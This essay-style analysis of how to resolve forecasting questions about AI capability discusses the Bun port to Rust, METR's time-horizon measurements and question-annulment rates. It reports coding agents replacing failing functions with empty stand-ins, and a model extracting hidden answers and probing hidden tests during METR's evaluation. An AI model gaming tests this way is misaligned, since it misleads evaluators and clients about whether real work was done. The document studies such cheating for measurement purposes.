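He planned the port with the model for about three hours, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. Two minutes into the full run, the agents began undoing each other's work, so he had the workflow changed to ban the commands responsible. When he later asked for code that compiled, the agents replaced some failing functions with empty stand-ins. He stopped this by adding a rule for the reviewing agents. He spent most of the 11 days reading the output and correcting the agents' instructions, and he decided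 when to merge the result.

Whether this counts as AI porting Bun depends on whose rules apply:

- Payment website: probably yes. The run itself broke the ban on further human input. But the survey only requires that a leading lab could build a system for the job within a year, and the lab could put Sumner's corrections into the instructions before the next attempt. New problems might still come up that need a person.
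- Ngo market: no. The job is far longer than ten minutes, and one success can't show that AI beats people at every task.
- Remote Labor Index: no, because the agents had help after receiving the brief. Under Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score*, the tools and the cost would probably have been acceptable.
- $1 million: no, even setting aside the profit target. The AI has to make the final decisions, and Sumner made them.
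- Time horizon: no. METR measures success rates on its own tasks without a supervisor, and a single supervised success doesn't give a rate.
- Automated coder: it is evidence in favour, but not enough. Human steering is allowed, and the port was very valuable if Sumner's estimates are right. But one project can't show that a company would rather give up its engineers, especially when an engineer had to run it.

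The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year to do the work. If so, the agents were cheaper as long as each engineer cost more than $55,000 a year, not counting Sumner's own time. At 2,000 hours per engineer, the work would have taken 6,000 hours, which is 375 times the 16 hours above which METR calls its measurements unreliable.

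The number of attempts depends on what counts as one. Charts in the web version of Sumner's post cover 135 builds that ran tests before the merge, and the last build passed on all six platforms. These builds count as one attempt if a judge sees only the final version, but as many if each build had to be a finished product. The first way of counting matches how a freelancer works, since she also tests her work many times before handing it over.

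Sumner has a stake in this account, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him. Nobody has tested his estimate of three engineers for a year. However, there is outside evidence that the result works. Willison (2026) searched his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, and found the names of 563 Rust source files. According to Willison, the Rust version had reached Bun's other users only as a preview as of July 19. This is adoption of the ported program, whereas adoption in the sense of the automated coder would mean that companies routinely give such ports to AI.

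The Bun port was also unusually well suited to agents, because they had a complete original to copy and a huge set of tests that people had already written. Agents building a new payment website would have only the customer's description, so their success with Bun is weaker evidence about that task than one might assume from the number of lines.

The port passed all the tests but is known to have broken 19 things that had worked before. The team has fixed them, and Sumner says the new version also fixes 128 older bugs. A judge who relied on the tests would have called the port a success on May 14, while one who required identical behaviour would have called it a failure.

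### When passing a test isn't success

The empty stand-ins in the Bun port would have satisfied anyone who checked only whether the code compiled. METR (2026) found a more serious version of this problem in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic tools.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests. The 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such runs:

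| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

For example, suppose a model makes ten runs at 16-hour tasks. It cheats in three, and of the other seven it succeeds in four and fails in three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if METR leaves those runs out and 70% if they count as successes. If the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, the 50% horizons under these three rules are about 11, 21 and 37 hours. If the odds fall more slowly, halving only when the length quadruples, the horizons are about 7, 28 and 87 hours.

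According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, so reclassifying a few runs can move the whole curve.

Runs in which the model cheated can be counted as failures, left out, or counted as successes. Counting them as failures reflects their value to a client, who wouldn't pay for a stolen answer, but it underestimates the model's ability if it could have done the task honestly. Leaving them out avoids judging them, but it assumes that the model would have done about as well on them as on the rest, which is too generous if it cheats mainly when a task is too hard. It also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Counting them as successes measures how well the model can obtain a passing score, which is useful to know about a system that might game other checks,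 but it is a poor measure of software skill.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post, though METR says their review didn't change its conclusions. METR also thinks the wording of its instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so even the cheating rate doesn't depend on the model alone.

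This choice alone could make a forecaster lose a bet. A question asking whether GPT-5.6 Sol has a 50% horizon of at least 24 hours would resolve to no under METR's usual rule and yes under the other two.

### Annulled and disputed questions

Bosse and colleagues estimate an annulment rate of 3.9% for their machine-written questions, based on the 100 that an expert resolved by hand, and put Metaculus's rate at about 8%. The 95% interval for their estimate is 1.1% to 8.4%, so the sample is too small to show that their questions are annulled less often than those on Metaculus.

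Bosse and colleagues kept only questions that their software had given the top mark for clarity. Even so, outside forecasters who reviewed 149 of them rejected 12 (8%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

Judges can also disagree about questions that nobody annuls. Bosse and colleagues had three copies of the same AI model resolve all 1,499 questions. Two of the copies had identical instructions but gave different answers to 70 questions, or nearly 5%. The automated system made four mistakes on the 100 questions that the expert checked.

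Besides failing data sources, Bosse and colleagues identify two main reasons questions are hard to judge. Some answers are in databases that a judge can search only by filling in forms. Others require proof that something too obscure to make the news did not happen. Many questions about agents require this kind of proof, because a company may succeed without announcing it.

Some disputes start because the rules change after people have forecast. In September 2025, the creator of Manifold's *Will the ARC Prize Foundation succeed at making a new benchmark* announced that limits on computing cost would not matter when judging the AI's result. A trader who had assumed that only affordable systems would count then held a different bet from the one she had intended. That same month, the creator of another Manifold market, on a sudden jump in how long AI can work on a task, decided to judge it by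 a measure reported by METR, although the original rules had accepted reports from several organisations and results on more than one kind of task.

Clarifications made after a question opens usually improve it, but they come too late for earlier forecasts. Bosse and colleagues write that disputes are frequent even on professionally edited platforms, though they don't give a rate. Questions about agents are probably disputed more often than average, because the benchmarks behind them change so quickly.

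### Rewriting the payment website question

In the survey's full description, Grace and colleagues ask for a site "including the frontend, backend, and secure payment integration". "Integration" suggests connecting the site to an existing payment company, so an ordinary online shop should be enough. The following version is precise enough for two people to reach the same answer independently.

A forecasting question could ask whether, in a test starting on December 1, 2027, a coding agent from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI will build at least 18 of 20 online shops without help. The test would cover the newest coding agent that each company sells to the public on November 1, 2027, with its default settings. The testing firm writes 20 specifications and keeps them secret until the test. Each describes a shop that takes card payments through a payment company's test mode, issues refunds and records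 orders. The agent may use free code libraries but not a ready-made shop. Once it has a specification, nobody sends it anything else, and any question it asks gets the automatic reply "Use your own judgement". It gets one run per specification, with at most 24 hours and $500 of computing. The shop must pass every step of a checklist written before the test. Two security testers then get one working day each, and the shop fails if either sees another customer's data, changes a price or obtains goods without paying. A run also fails if the agent reads the checklist or interferes with the test. The forecasting platform names the testing firm before forecasting opens and treats the firm's published report as final. If no report appears by March 31, 2028, the platform annuls the question.

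The clause on the system prevents arguments about what a lab could build, but it changes the question from what is feasible to what three companies' products can do. A better agent from another company wouldn't count, nor would one that a lab hadn't released. Because the test date is fixed, a yes in December 2027 doesn't show whether the ability arrived that month or a year earlier.

Secret specifications prevent a developer from training its agent on the exact shops in the test, but they also prevent forecasters from seeing how hard the shops are. Test mode avoids the need for a bank contract, but it leaves out real fraud and disputed payments. The ban on ready-made shops rules out a starting point that a sensible developer might well choose.

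The automatic reply makes the ban on help easy to check, but it also penalises an agent for asking the questions a good contractor would ask. Supervised work like the Bun port would not count, however much time it saved.

With one run per shop, nobody can choose the best of several attempts. Requiring 18 successes makes luck less important. If the runs are independent, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time would pass about 92% of the time, while one that succeeds 70% of the time would pass about 4% of the time. If all three agents had the 70% success rate, there would be a 10% chance that at least one passed. The survey didn't require this reliability, so the answer could be no even if the original milestone had been met. The $500 limit also rules out an agent that costs $5,000 per shop, which a large retailer might gladly pay.

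The quality rules are the most expensive part. Three agents would produce up to 60 shops, and two testers per shop would need up to 120 working days in total. At an assumed $1,000 a day, testing would cost up to $120,000, plus up to $30,000 for computing. The firm could save money by dropping an agent after its third failure, but few forecasting platforms would pay even half that sum for one question. The checklist also limits what the testers can reject, so a shop can pass even if its design confuses customers or it has a security flaw outside the three listed.

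The cheating rule follows METR's usual practice and has the same drawback, since an agent may fail for cheating on a shop it could have built honestly. The final clause protects forecasters if the firm goes bankrupt or loses interest. If a missing report counted as a no, they would partly be predicting the firm's reliability. Annulling the question avoids that but wastes the work they put into their forecasts.

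The new question still leaves out things a shop owner would want to know, such as whether the agent can make changes she asks for six months later. Bosse and colleagues treat clear resolution as a primary quality of a good question and relevance to decisions as a secondary one. That order suits their purpose of comparing forecasters, but the shop owner would reverse it. A platform could ask the same people both the survey's question and the precise one. If they gave the survey's question a 95% chance and the precise one 50%, most of their doubt would be about the added conditions, not about whether AI can build the site.
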